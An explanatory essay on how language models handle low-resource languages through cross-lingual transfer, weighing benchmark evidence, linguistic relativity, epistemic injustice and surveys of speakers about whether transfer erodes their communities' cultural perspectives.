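# Does cross-lingual transfer erode the culture and perspective of low-resource language communities in language models?

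## How a model comes to use a language it has barely seen

A language model is a program that learns to predict text and can then answer questions, translate and write. Most of the text it learns from is in a few languages, above all English, but it can also work in many others, including some that make up a tiny share of its training data. It does this through cross-lingual transfer, which means using in one language what it learned from data in another. Critics think speakers of those smaller languages also lose something, because the model carries over the outlook it learned from text in the dominant languages.

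### Languages with little text

A low-resource language has little digital text or speech for a model to train on, unlike a high-resource language such as English or Chinese. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025) report that there are more than 7,000 living languages, of which around 1,500 have easily available data. They add that the amount of data depends less on how many people speak a language than on who had money and early access to computers.

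*Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a collection of cleaned web text in 100 languages, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The collection had 55.6 billion tokens of English, 7.8 billion of Danish, 248 million of Mongolian and 10 million of Sundanese. Danish has about six million speakers, far fewer than Sundanese, a language of western Java with over thirty million. Esperanto, an invented language, had nearly three times as much text as Hausa, one of the largest languages of West Africa.

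Some languages have plenty of speech but little writing. About 10 million people in seven West African countries speak Maninka, Pular or Susu, and in some places 68% of them cannot read. Moussa Doumbouya, Lisa Einstein and Chris Piech give these figures in *Why AI Needs to Be Able to Understand All the World's Languages*, published in Scientific American. They found their training data in radio station archives.

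N|uu, a language of South Africa's Northern Cape, is low-resource in another way. By the 2010s it had only a few elderly fluent speakers, and much of the material in it was recorded by them and visiting linguists. Conneau and colleagues found that a model usually needs at least a few hundred megabytes of text to learn a language. Unlike Sundanese speakers, N|uu speakers could not produce that much even if somebody paid for the collecting, so any model that handles N|uu will have to rely on other languages.

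Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) points out that data in low-resource languages such as Swahili and Burmese is scarce, and often also of poor quality and unrepresentative of how people live and talk. Efforts to collect better data can fail for reasons unrelated to computing. Peppin and colleagues describe 35 volunteers who set out to write Burmese examples for an open multilingual model and withdrew when civil war broke out.

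### One question in Mongolian

Suppose a herder asks a model, in Mongolian, what to do about a ewe that will not let her lamb suckle. The process that leads to an answer starts long before the question. It is easiest to follow in the simpler models of 2019, where researchers first studied it.

The developers begin with a vocabulary, a fixed list of word pieces that covers all the languages. Conneau and colleagues used 250,000 pieces for their 100 languages. Mongolian in Cyrillic letters shares some pieces with Russian, and shares digits and web addresses with nearly every language. A language with little text gets few whole words on the list, so its sentences tend to break into more pieces. Peppin and colleagues show that ChatGPT needed more of these pieces, or tokens, for the same content in less well-resourced scripts, which costs users more money.

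The next step is pretraining. A program hides some of the pieces in a sentence, the model predicts them from the rest, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The model uses the same parameters for every language. The training text isn't labeled by language, and English sentences aren't matched with Mongolian sentences that mean the same thing.

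English would swamp everything else if the developers drew text in proportion to its amount, so they draw the small languages more often. If *p*ᵢ is the share of language *i* in all the sentences, the chance of drawing from it is

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^α

and Conneau and colleagues set α to 0.3. Their English text was 224 times as large as their Mongolian. With tokens as a rough stand-in for sentences, the exponent reduces that ratio to about 5 to 1. Each Mongolian sentence therefore comes round some 44 times as often as each English one. This gives Mongolian more weight, but it adds no new Mongolian.

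The third stage needs only English data. Developers show the model examples of a task, such as questions with their correct answers, and adjust its parameters until it does the task well. Many such examples exist in English, but there are few or none in Mongolian.

The same parameters then process the herder's question. The model turns the question into a long list of numbers, called a representation. If pretraining has brought this representation close to that of the same question in English, whatever the model learned to do with the English version also works on the Mongolian one. Researchers call this zero-shot transfer because the model saw zero examples of the task in the language of the question.

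Experiments on multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model trained on Wikipedia text in 104 languages, support this picture. In *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019) took 5,000 English sentences with their German translations and computed the average difference between mBERT's representations of each sentence and its translation. They then added that average to each English sentence's representation and looked for the nearest German sentence. In all but the lowest layers, it was the correct translation more than half the time. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) divides mBERT into two parts. The lower layers represent different languages in similar ways, which transfer depends on. The upper layers perform the task and depend little on the language.

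mBERT only labelled text. A present-day assistant must also write its reply in Mongolian, for which it draws on whatever Mongolian it has seen, while the advice about ewes can come from anywhere. (Whether the layers in between work in something like English is a separate question.) Today's leading models are also rarely zero-shot in the strict sense. They have probably seen a good deal of Mongolian, perhaps with questions and answers among it, and developers seldom disclose how much. When a laboratory reports a "zero-shot score", it usually means that the prompt contained no worked examples, which is a different matter.

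### The discovery, 2019 and 2020

Pires and colleagues trained mBERT to mark parts of speech in Urdu, which uses Arabic script, and then tested it on Hindi, which uses Devanagari. It got 91% right without any labelled Hindi, compared with 97% after training on Hindi itself. Wu and Dredze (*Beto, Bentz, Becas*, 2019) tested mBERT on five tasks across 39 languages and found it competitive with the best published methods on each task.

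Transfer had clear limits. From English to Japanese, part-of-speech accuracy was 49%. Pires and colleagues suspected word order, since Japanese, like Mongolian, puts the verb last. Script mattered as well. A version trained on Hindi and English scored 87% on mixed Hindi-English text when the Hindi was in its own script, and 50% when it was in Latin letters. They guessed that numbers and web addresses, which look alike in every language, lead the model to represent the languages in similar ways. Two years later, *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer* (2021) still described the mechanism as "not fully understood".

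Conneau and colleagues then built XLM-R, training it on their much larger web collection instead of Wikipedia. In their main test, the model had to decide whether the second of two sentences followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. After training on English examples only, mBERT had scored 50% in Swahili and XLM-R scored 74%, where guessing gives 33%. XLM-R also beat an English-only model that was given the Swahili translated into English, which scored 67%.

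Part of the gain in XLM-R, which people often cite as a success of transfer, came from Swahili text. The same researchers trained models on single languages, and the Swahili model scored 60% when trained on Wikipedia and 71% when trained on web text. They also found that going from 7 languages to 100 in a model of fixed size lowered average accuracy from 71.8% to 67.7%, because more languages had to share the same parameters. They named this the "curse of multilinguality", and it affects larger models less.

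### How large the gap is in late 2026

The best models answer translated exam questions almost as well in Swahili and Yoruba as in English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports each model's score on a broad test of knowledge as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.2% in Swahili and 98.5% in Yoruba, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 87.0% in Yoruba. The best Yoruba figure in an earlier version of the page, which covered older models and used a different translation of the test, was 78.9%.

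Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSEA*, found the same split between large and small models for Southeast Asian languages. They had professionals translate tests into 12 languages, eight of them low-resource, including Lao, Khmer and Sundanese.

| Model | Maths, English | Maths, low-resource | Reading, English | Reading, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 99.2 | 96.4 | 87.9 | 81.7 |
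| Gemma-3-27B | 96.0 | 83.6 | 85.5 | 73.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.6 | 38.8 | 71.1 | 37.2 |

Llama-3.1-8B is old, but schools and local developers can run small open models like it on their own machines, so the bottom row matters more than the model's age suggests. Even the smallest languages here have millions of speakers, so the results are no guide to languages with very few speakers, such as N|uu.

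A better score in a low-resource language doesn't necessarily mean better transfer, because the model may have improved at everything. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) correct for this general improvement. They ask a model each question ten times in the source language, usually English, and ten times in the others. They then fit the line *t* = *ms*, where *s* is the share of correct answers in the source language and *t* is the share in the others, and use the slope *m* to measure transfer. A slope of 1 means the model does as well in the other languages as in the source. Across 20 models, the median slope rose from 0.90 to 0.97 between older and newer models on school mathematics, and from 0.75 to 0.93 on a harder exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning.

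Factual recall showed no such progress. The models were tested in eleven languages on questions from Wikipedia articles that exist only in another language. Transfer was weaker where the script changed, with a slope of 0.62 against 0.79 within the same script. Bajpai and colleagues think this matters little in practice, because a model can search the web. That is fair for facts with a Wikipedia page, but searching does not help with things nobody has put online.

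Models' command of the language itself also lags. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) tested the linguistic ability of open models on a scale where guessing would score 50%. The largest model in each family scored between 60% and 69% in the languages with the least data, while the best reached almost 99% in those with the most. Translation is improving faster. According to *M-GATE* (2026), average translation quality for low-resource languages rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive models, and the best recent models reach about 0.74. The score for high-resource languages is 0.85.

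Models also handle some "low-resource" languages much better than others. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that Gemini 2.0, a model now several generations old, performed close to its English level when sorting texts by topic in Swahili, Zulu, Kinyarwanda and Amharic. It did worst in Wolof, Luganda and Oromo.

*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) compares eight models in English and Mongolian in a small test with 50 questions, graded by another model. Five models trained mostly on English averaged 92.2% in English and 87.3% in Mongolian. Across all eight, accuracy fell from 78.5% in English to 62.7% in Mongolian, and fluency fell from 100% to 87.5%. Nearly all of the fluency loss came from Aya Expanse, whose Mongolian was garbled. Beibitkhan's figures imply that the other seven averaged at least 98% for fluency but were still less accurate in Mongolian, so a herder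 could not tell from the quality of their Mongolian that their advice had become less reliable.

Longer tasks widen the gap again, even in big languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on email, calendar and similar tasks in ten languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Spanish. All seven did worse than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Faulty translation of the tasks explains about a third of the gap, and model errors explain more than half. The gap is unlikely to be smaller in Mongolian than in Japanese.

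### Two worries, and the case for access

One worry is the content of the answers. English-language advice on the herder's problem is to pen the ewe and lamb together, or to hold the ewe still while the lamb feeds. Mongolian herders also sing a chant to the ewe until she accepts the lamb. A model that learned about sheep mostly from English may recommend the pen, in fluent Mongolian. The advice would be sound, but it would come from another culture's way of keeping animals. The same can happen with questions of value, such as what a grown son owes his parents. Peppin and colleagues describe the general risk that people may get answers that "do not reflect their cultural experience or social history".

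A model can reach 98.5% of its English exam score in Yoruba by carrying English-language knowledge over intact. This is what critics fear, so high scores don't answer their concern. Safety training may carry over in the same way. Olofsson (2026), in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*, cites a benchmark to which 155 experts in six countries contributed. It showed that safety categories from Western settings miss harms specific to African settings.

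The other worry is that successful transfer will discourage the collection of new text. If a model does well in Yoruba using knowledge from other languages, a company or ministry has less reason to pay for new Yoruba text, and what Yoruba speakers would have written never gets collected. This would be a loss even if all the model's answers were culturally appropriate. Olofsson comes close to this argument when she says developers treat transfer as a "shortcut to coverage", but her main complaint is that communities have no control over the data, which more collection alone would not fix. Benchmark scores cannot show whether good transfer reduces collection, because that depends on how budgets are spent. Good transfer would be a poor technical reason to collect less, given how much XLM-R gained from extra Swahili text.

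The usefulness of a working model counts against both. Doumbouya and his colleagues describe Aissatou, a woman in a Guinean village who could not add the researchers' numbers to her phone because it required reading and French, and she speaks Susu. They estimate that 700 million people cannot read, and argue that speech technology could bring them farming information and medical care. Peppin and colleagues add that as language models become part of ordinary services, people whose languages are missing from them will fall further behind. Without a model that has a foreign outlook, someone in Aissatou's position may have no service at all.

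Access does not always require borrowing from English, however. A speech model described in Scientific American learned from 142 hours of noisy West African radio and, by design, used no data from unrelated high-resource languages. It recognised speech about as well as a Facebook model trained on six times as much data of better quality, and it was clearly better at telling West African languages apart. But training on radio archives only enabled it to recognise speech. The medical and farming information must come from other sources, and much of it is written only in languages like French and English.

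## Deciding what would count as losing a culture or perspective

People use "loss of culture" to describe three different problems. A model may leave out a community's knowledge, as when it advises a Mongolian herder about an animal pen but doesn't mention the chant herders use. It may answer with another society's morality when a son asks what he owes his parents. Or a company may build a product from a community's language without its permission. Better data would fix some of these problems but not others.

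### Four meanings of culture

*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022), a paper on natural language processing (NLP), lists four ways cultures differ in their use of language. The first is form and style. Polish speakers can offer help with a command, whereas English speakers would find that rude and ask a question. The second is common ground, which is what members of a culture can assume everybody knows, including the categories they use to sort the world. The third is "aboutness", or what people care to talk about. Researchers often test software on beer reviews, for example, which mean little to people who don't drink beer. The fourth is objectives and values.

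It is easier to judge what a model could lose by dividing it into facts, norms, distinctions and standing. Facts about a way of life fall under common ground and aboutness in the scheme, and norms fall under values. Distinctions are the categories that a language's words and grammar mark. Standing is a community's position of speaking for itself. The scheme has no separate heading for standing, although Hershcovich and colleagues warn researchers against imposing their own goals on communities.

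A model that applies one place's everyday knowledge everywhere loses facts about other places. An English collection of common-sense examples includes the inference that someone with four children is more likely to go trick-or-treating than someone with none. Translated into Mongolian, this example would teach a model about Halloween but not about local knowledge, such as facts about sheep. The same collection can also displace norms. In one example, many people disapprove of a widower who starts dating again after one week rather than one year. A model that learned this in translation might present an American view of mourning as universal.

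Machine translation can lose distinctions that a language makes in its vocabulary. Mongolian has no everyday word for "brother", only a word for an elder brother and another for a younger sibling. *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity* (Bella, Helm and colleagues, 2024) reports that machine translators turned "My brother is three years younger than me" into a grammatical Mongolian sentence meaning that the speaker's elder brother was three years younger. Swahili has different words for raw and cooked rice, and the translators rendered "This rice is tasty" as praise for raw rice. They have since added correct versions as second or third suggestions, and a leading model today would probably get both sentences right.

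The case of the Māori broadcaster Te Hiku illustrates standing. Te Hiku recorded and transcribed Māori speech, refused to sell or license the data to non-Māori developers, and trained its own speech recogniser for its radio archive. Markl, Hall-Lew and Lai (2024), in *Language Technologies as if People Mattered*, contrast this with OpenAI's Whisper, which was trained on more than a thousand hours of Māori speech with no meaningful involvement of Māori speakers. Even if Whisper transcribed Māori perfectly and kept every fact, norm and distinction intact, Te Hiku's complaint about that lack of involvement would remain.

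Giving community members standing to judge what counts as a loss also has practical value. In a paper on the misrepresentation of languages, Bella and colleagues translate the Māori word *teina* as an elder sibling of the speaker's own sex. It means a younger sibling of the same sex, and a Māori speaker could have corrected the error.

### The erosion argument

Critics rarely set out the case against transfer in full. It has roughly these steps:

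1. Language communities hold distinct perspectives.
2. What their members say and write carries those perspectives.
3. Where a model has little of that material, transfer fills the gap with content from elsewhere.
4. So the community loses its perspective.

Even if the premises are true, they show only that the perspective will be missing from the model, not that the community will lose it. For example, a herder can still sing a chant that her phone has never recorded. For the community to lose anything, people must also come to rely on the model where they would once have asked a neighbour or written something themselves. Whether they do depends on their habits, which can't be determined by testing the model alone.

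Whether a community loses something also depends on what the model is compared with. If an assistant gives Aissatou French medical advice in Susu, her village in Guinea loses little compared with having no model, but it may lose a lot compared with having an assistant built on what Susu speakers say. For N|uu, which has only a few elderly speakers, the comparison with no model is the only realistic one. Critics tend to compare a model with a better-built one, and defenders tend to compare it with none, so they can agree on every fact about the model and still disagree about whether it did harm.

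### Whether a language brings an outlook with it

People who say that communities hold distinct perspectives sometimes also mean that a community's language shapes how its speakers think. Linguists call this idea linguistic relativity, or the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, after Edward Sapir and Benjamin Lee Whorf. EBSCO's *Linguistic relativity (Sapir-Whorf hypothesis)* notes that neither man framed it as a hypothesis, and distinguishes a strong form, in which language determines thought, from a weak form, in which language influences it.

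Researchers usually use colour to test whether language affects perception. Russian has no general word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* (lighter) and *siniy* (darker). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) showed 21 Russian and 21 English speakers three blue squares at a time and asked which of the bottom two matched the top one. When the shades were close, Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds to answer if the two bottom squares had different Russian names and 1,288 if they had the same name. English speakers showed no such difference.

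The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse an eight-digit number, but remained when they had to remember a visual pattern. This suggests that they were using the color words while they looked at the shades. Yet English speakers put the boundary in almost exactly the same place when asked to divide the same shades into light and dark. Winawer and colleagues concluded that Russian speakers cannot avoid making this distinction, although English speakers are also able to make it.

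They chose a matching task with a right answer because the psychologist Steven Pinker had objected to earlier experiments, which mostly tested memory for colours or judgements of similarity. He called the version of the hypothesis that those experiments supported "banal". People who have a name for a colour have an extra way to remember it. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes one such memory test, in which speakers of English and of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, each did better when the colours fell on opposite sides of a boundary in their own language.

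Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020), in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, repeated the matching task with more trials for each pair of colours and found no advantage at the Russian blue boundary. In a second experiment, Russian speakers were faster across the boundary between light blue and green, so the method could detect such effects. The blue boundary also moved when the experimenters showed more light shades or more dark ones. They suspect that the 2007 result came from the darkest pairs, which are harder to tell apart and all fell on one side of the boundary. Their test differed from the original because their monitor could not show five of the 20 blues, and all their Russian speakers had learned a second language by the age of seven, which might have weakened an effect.

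Even if the 2007 result is right, the effect is only about an eighth of a second on a hard visual task. That is much less than a difference in worldview, so the colour experiments give little reason to think that a community loses its outlook when a model blurs a distinction.

The erosion argument doesn't need linguistic relativity in any case. Mongolian herders know things about sheep that Danish office workers don't, because they keep sheep. The strong form would even hurt the argument. If Mongolian determined the thoughts that people could express in it, a model that wrote good Mongolian would bring the Mongolian outlook along with the grammar. Critics fear a model that speaks fluent Mongolian with a foreign outlook, and such a model is possible only if language and outlook can separate. (A believer in the strong form could reply that the model's Mongolian is really English in Mongolian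 words, but then it isn't good Mongolian.)

The distinctions a language draws still matter because they can affect which ideas its speakers notice. The Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu argued that the language we speak shapes how we understand truth. His own language, Akan, uses the same expression for "is true" and "is a fact", so the theory that a statement is true when it corresponds to a fact sounds empty in Akan. *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (2023) cites his view that English-speaking philosophers could learn about truth from such languages. Wiredu could explain this point in English, but it took somebody who knew Akan to notice it. Little in English text would prompt a model that learned its philosophy there to produce the same idea.

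### Communities without a single outlook

Speaking of "the Mongolian perspective" can be criticized as essentialism, which means treating a group as if all its members shared a fixed nature. Many Mongolians live in apartments in Ulaanbaatar and have never handled a ewe, and some herders would rather call a vet than use the chant. A model that offered the chant to everyone who wrote in Mongolian would caricature them, and some would find it insulting.

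Markl and colleagues see the problem in how researchers link language to identity. Connecting ways of speaking to categories such as race or class helps researchers find out whom a technology serves badly, but it also risks stereotyping people and hides how differently members of one group speak. Bagheri Nezhad (2026), in *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing*, reviews more than 50 papers and reports a similar complaint about tests of cultural knowledge, many of which treat culture as static and national. A survey he cites of 105 such tests found them concentrated on majority populations and dominant languages. A model could do well on these tests and still ignore a minority within a country.

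Traditions also change, and members of a community disagree about which ones should. Hershcovich and colleagues say their field is in an "impossible position" because it should respect each culture's values but avoid reinforcing attitudes that hurt some of that culture's own members. A daughter-in-law, for example, may welcome a model that doesn't repeat what her husband's family says about her duties. They propose working with members of the culture, who are best placed to judge what outsiders may challenge. That leaves open which members to work with, and researchers are unlikely to ask the daughter-in-law.

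The charge of essentialism defeats the claim that each community has one outlook, but not the claim that the range of views among Mongolians differs from the range among Americans. The erosion argument requires only the second claim. By this standard, a model erodes a perspective when its answers leave out views that are common in the community, or shift the balance among them towards what outsiders think. A herder who prefers the vet is then part of the Mongolian range. To prove a loss, critics would need many answers from the model and a fair sample of what members think, rather than one answer that sounds foreign.

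### Text in a language and the views of its speakers

The second premise is that what members say and write expresses their perspective. Developers usually interpret this as a claim about text in the community's language, but that interpretation has several flaws.

One language can serve many cultures. Hershcovich and colleagues reject the assumption that English carries a single set of worldviews, and mention that a standard Spanish model does not distinguish between Spain and Argentina. Conversely, the Nordic countries share much of their culture but speak several languages. Developers who sample small languages more often during training, as Conneau and colleagues did with Mongolian, therefore balance languages rather than cultures, and the people who write the most still dominate within each language.

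Markl and colleagues point out that most people in the world also use more than one language, and many mix them within a sentence. They call the idea that languages are clearly separate an ideology that dictionaries, schools and states have helped to spread. Some of a community's perspective is therefore already in the data for a bigger language. Wole Soyinka, for example, grew up speaking Yoruba and wrote his plays in English. When a model transfers knowledge from English to Yoruba, a little of that knowledge is originally Yoruba. How much depends on who in the community writes in English, which in most places means educated and urban people.

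Collecting every page ever written in Susu would still miss most of what Susu speakers know, because herders sing the chant and learn it from each other, and many speakers do not read or write. The premise holds better for speech than for text, so recordings such as the West African radio archives are more valuable than their word count suggests.

### What fills the gap

Much of the knowledge that transfer brings in is not specific to any community, such as that a glass breaks when dropped on a hard floor or that a crying baby may be hungry. Hershcovich and colleagues would like models to take such universal knowledge from well-documented cultures while giving smaller ones an equal voice on everything else. They warn that too much transfer from well-documented cultures leads to cultural homogenisation. But models have no labels that separate universal knowledge from culture-specific knowledge.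 Early methods for linking languages assumed that all languages arrange meanings in much the same way. But when researchers asked native speakers in non-Western cultures to choose the concepts for an image collection, about a quarter of the concepts had no match in a standard database of English word meanings.

Bella and colleagues tested how an English-centred design affects dictionary-like databases that connect words across languages, using 32 concepts from areas such as kinship and food. A database whose concepts were all English word meanings could represent 68% of the connections for English and only about 50% for the Asian languages. One whose concepts were not tied to any language could represent 86% to 92% for all nine languages. The English-centred database lost connections because of its design, and adding words would not have fixed that.

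For language models, the same researchers have a result that favours the defenders. They define bias as

*b* = σ / μ

where μ is a system's average performance across languages and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the languages spread around that average. On a question-answering test in 12 languages, *b* was 0.31 for the smallest of Google's PaLM models, 0.08 for the largest and 0.05 for its successor, PaLM-2. The better model was also the fairer one.

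But a model that carried English knowledge into all 12 languages equally well would get a perfect score of zero, so a good score is no better an answer to the critics than high exam scores are. The formula can detect a cultural loss only if the performance measure can. A test of Google Translate on 50 sentences with kinship terms used a measure that can, and the average error in meaning was 0.34 for Russian and 1.12 for Mongolian.

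Models can also transfer knowledge from languages other than English. Japanese and Korean, like Mongolian, have separate words for elder and younger brothers, and both have far more text, so a model could in principle learn the distinction from them. Hershcovich and colleagues cite evidence that choosing the source language with culture in mind improves results on tasks that depend on how people use language in context, although developers rarely do this.

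### Epistemic injustice

Some critics object to transfer on grounds of justice, whatever its effect on the quality of answers. The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls wrongs done to people as knowers "epistemic injustice". In testimonial injustice, a listener gives a speaker too little credit because of prejudice. In hermeneutical injustice, a group cannot make sense of its experience, or get others to understand it, because their society's shared concepts don't cover it. Fricker's best-known example is sexual harassment before there was a name for it.

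Paula Helm, Gábor Bella and their colleagues apply this to language technology. Developers build a tool around the concepts of a dominant language, usually without meaning to exclude anybody. The tool can then represent other languages only where their distinctions happen to match. Speakers of those languages who need the tool must simplify what they say, while speakers of the dominant language can say exactly what they mean. As such tools become a normal part of communication, other people stop encountering the concepts that don't fit. Helm and her colleagues consider this hermeneutical injustice and part of a colonial pattern in which one people's knowledge is the standard for everyone else's.

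Bella and colleagues also blame the way researchers work. They report that 83% of the papers at the field's leading conference between 2013 and 2021 were about English. People who build tools for small languages often cannot read those languages, and bring in native speakers only to label or check data. Bella and colleagues want communities to share in the design and own the results. Their own database covers more than 2,100 languages, but they concede that it started from an English hierarchy of concepts and still reflects an Anglo-Saxon view.

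*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) extends the argument to language models. In its account, testimonial injustice includes mistranslating or downranking what people say in non-dominant languages, and hermeneutical injustice occurs when the training data for a language lack the words or concepts that a community needs.

This stretches Fricker's terms. A Swahili speaker who distinguishes raw rice from cooked rice has a concept that the translation tool lacks. Her position resembles Fricker's cases only when she depends on the tool to be understood, for instance in an asylum interview through machine translation. Testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced listener, and the people who build or trust a model fit that role more naturally than the model does. The point about design also fits databases and translation through English better than it fits large language models, which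 have no fixed list of English concepts and can learn a new distinction from enough examples. The complaint about who makes the decisions carries over best.

Concerns about epistemic injustice can also support the case for cross-lingual transfer. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) describes an injustice of access, in which speakers of under-represented languages get different information because developers gave their languages low priority. Transfer is the main remedy for this. Aissatou suffers an injustice of access if she cannot get medical information in Susu, but she may suffer a hermeneutical injustice if she gets it only in French categories. Most people in her position would probably consider the lack of access worse, though confirming this would require asking them.

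### Which data transfer can replace

Successful transfer reduces the need for some data, especially labelled examples of a task. Whether it can replace other data depends on the kind of loss being considered.

| What could go missing | What other languages can supply | What has to come from the community |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Knowledge that holds everywhere, and local facts that outsiders have written down | Facts that nobody has recorded |
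| Norms | Norms that the communities happen to share | Members' own judgements, with their disagreements, collected again as views change |
| Distinctions | Distinctions that a better-documented language also makes | Examples of how speakers use the rest |
| Standing | Nothing | Decisions about collection, use and ownership |

Ethnographers have described the chant in English, so a model could learn about it without any Mongolian text. But it would learn an outsider's account, and its description might include little about which words and melody to use with which animal. Hershcovich and colleagues hold that, for this kind of knowledge, "there is no substitute for a larger representation of minority cultures" in the data. Bagheri Nezhad's review partly supports them, finding that models handle cultural questions better after training on native speakers' preferences, and that covering more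 languages does not automatically produce this competence.

Even a developer who trusts transfer completely needs some native data to test it. If a program translates both the training examples and the test from English, a model that has absorbed American assumptions will pass because the test contains the same assumptions. Hershcovich and colleagues therefore describe a cheaper compromise, in which developers pay for culturally careful data only for testing. In one such project, translators of an English reasoning test could replace a concept that made no sense in their language with one that did. A few hundred good questions cost far less than a training collection, so even developers with small budgets should have some.

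Gathering data about a community does not give outsiders the standing to decide what would count as losing its culture. Cooper, Heldreth and Hutchinson (2024), in *"It's how you do things that matters"*, interviewed 17 researchers who work in or with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities in Australia. Most said that these communities want language technology mainly to pass on their culture. Some urged developers to consider what people gain from making the technology, such as the skills to build their own tools. Most of the interviewees were not Indigenous, so this is second-hand evidence of what the communities want. If it is right, a company that relies on transfer to avoid working with speakers denies them one of the things they wanted from the project, even if the model is good.

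## Asking speakers whether they want their language in a model

Few researchers have asked speakers of low-resource languages what technology they want, and no published survey appears to cover large language models specifically. Existing surveys and interviews are about tools such as translation, speech recognition, spellcheckers and voice assistants. Language models can now do most of these jobs, so the answers are still relevant. Most respondents wanted at least some tools in their language, but they disagreed about which ones, and those fluent in a bigger language were often less interested.

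### Two large surveys

Indonesia has more than 700 regional languages besides the national language, Indonesian. Al Kautsar, Susanto and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Indonesians Really Need from Language Technology?*, report on an online questionnaire that they sent out in late 2024 through teachers, universities, journalists and language groups. They kept 811 responses, from speakers of 70 languages, after removing people who failed simple attention checks. Respondents rated the importance of six tools, and the researchers turned the ratings into a score between 0 and 1:

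score = (3*a* + 2*b* + *c*) / 3*n*

Here *a* is the number of people who called the tool "very important", *b* the number who called it "important", *c* the number who called it "not very important", and *n* the total number who answered. If everyone had chosen "important", the score would be 0.67.

Search scored highest at 0.86, followed by translation at 0.77. Grammar checkers, speech tools and digital assistants all scored between 0.66 and 0.70. The most popular translation direction was from a regional language into Indonesian, followed by the reverse. Speakers of threatened languages rated every tool above the average. The 17 speakers of moribund languages, which are closest to disappearing, rated everything except search below the average, and grammar checkers 35% below, but this group is too small to support a conclusion.

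About 93% of respondents were excited about AI, and 36% had concerns. About 87% knew that digital assistants could give them false information, but only 46% regularly checked the answers. This is weak evidence that people might come to rely on a model, which must happen for the erosion argument to hold.

*What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* (Blaschke, Purschke and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 327 speakers of German dialects and related regional languages, most of whom probably also speak Standard German. A voice assistant that understands dialect was the most popular tool, with 71% in favour and 20% against. Only 48% wanted one that answers in dialect. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%. Most respondents (59%) opposed spellcheckers, and several said they wanted their spelling to show how people in their area speak. Others doubted that a machine would get their dialect right.

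Many of these respondents wanted a machine to understand them but not to talk like them. This distinction matters because critics of transfer object mainly to what a model says in a community's language. A model that understood Bavarian but answered in Standard German would satisfy most of the respondents without adding bad Bavarian to the web.

Opinions also varied by region. 87% of Swiss respondents, whose dialects have high prestige, wanted an assistant that understands dialect. Speakers of Low German, a declining language with official recognition, were more interested than other German and Austrian respondents in translation, spellcheckers and chatbots that reply in their language.

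### Creoles, and the effect of speaking a bigger language

A creole is a language that grew out of contact between several others, often under slavery or colonial rule. For *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (2022), Lent, Ogueji and colleagues talked to experts on creoles and recruited 37 speakers through Twitter and Reddit. When they asked whether people wanted or needed language technology, the answers ranged from "Yes!" to "Why would you waste time doing that?!"

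The answer depended largely on how well the community spoke the local prestige language, typically English, French or Portuguese. Only a minority of Haitians speak French, and there was strong demand for tools in Haitian Creole. Nearly all speakers of Hawaiian Pidgin are fluent in English, and they had trouble thinking of a use for tools in Pidgin. Public acceptance of the language also mattered. Most speakers of Papiamento know Dutch and most speakers of Singlish know standard English, but Papiamento is a recognised language of Aruba, and its speakers were more likely than Singlish speakers to welcome new tools.

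With only 37 people spread over several creoles, some of these comparisons rest on a handful of speakers and what the experts said. The pattern is still plausible, and the study also shows how specific people's wishes can be. Haitians mostly welcomed spellcheckers, while speakers of Nigerian Pidgin rejected them because they value being able to vary how they write. Hawaiian Pidgin speakers complained that navigation assistants could not understand their accent or pronounce local street names. They had little use for a Pidgin model but wanted the English one to work for them.

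### Indigenous languages

*Ethical Considerations for Machine Translation of Indigenous Languages* (Mager et al., 2023) surveyed 22 activists, teachers and community leaders from Indigenous communities in the Americas, including Quechua, Aymara, Maya and Zapotec. A strong majority thought machine translation would benefit their language, which surprised the researchers. Respondents hoped to use it in hospitals and government offices, and expected it to help teachers and raise their language's status. Fourteen approved of translating medical topics, and the same number approved of translating material about culture and traditions.

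They worried most about quality, especially for cultural terms that make sense only in the original language. One person feared that experts would try to standardise a language with many variants. Opinion was almost evenly split on whether researchers should release an experimental system that still makes mistakes. Supporters thought it could improve over time, while one opponent said learners would pick up its errors.

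Better translation would not resolve every objection. Seventeen of the 22 respondents said their community had no restrictions on sharing the language with outsiders, but some did not want sacred songs or ceremonies translated at all. Others said their communities hold meetings in their own language partly so that outsiders cannot follow, and better translation would make those meetings less private.

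Where only a few fluent speakers remain, people care most about producing new ones. *Not always about you* (Liu, Richardson and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 23 teachers of four endangered North American languages, including Karuk, a Californian language with about 25 speakers. All but one of the teachers thought learning apps were useful, and 19 thought speech recognition could be. One dissenter said speech recognition brought money to linguists and texts to archives, but "doesn't create new speakers". Karuk elders saw value in written records, but not as a replacement for conversation. One elder wanted all the speakers to meet and talk at least once a month.

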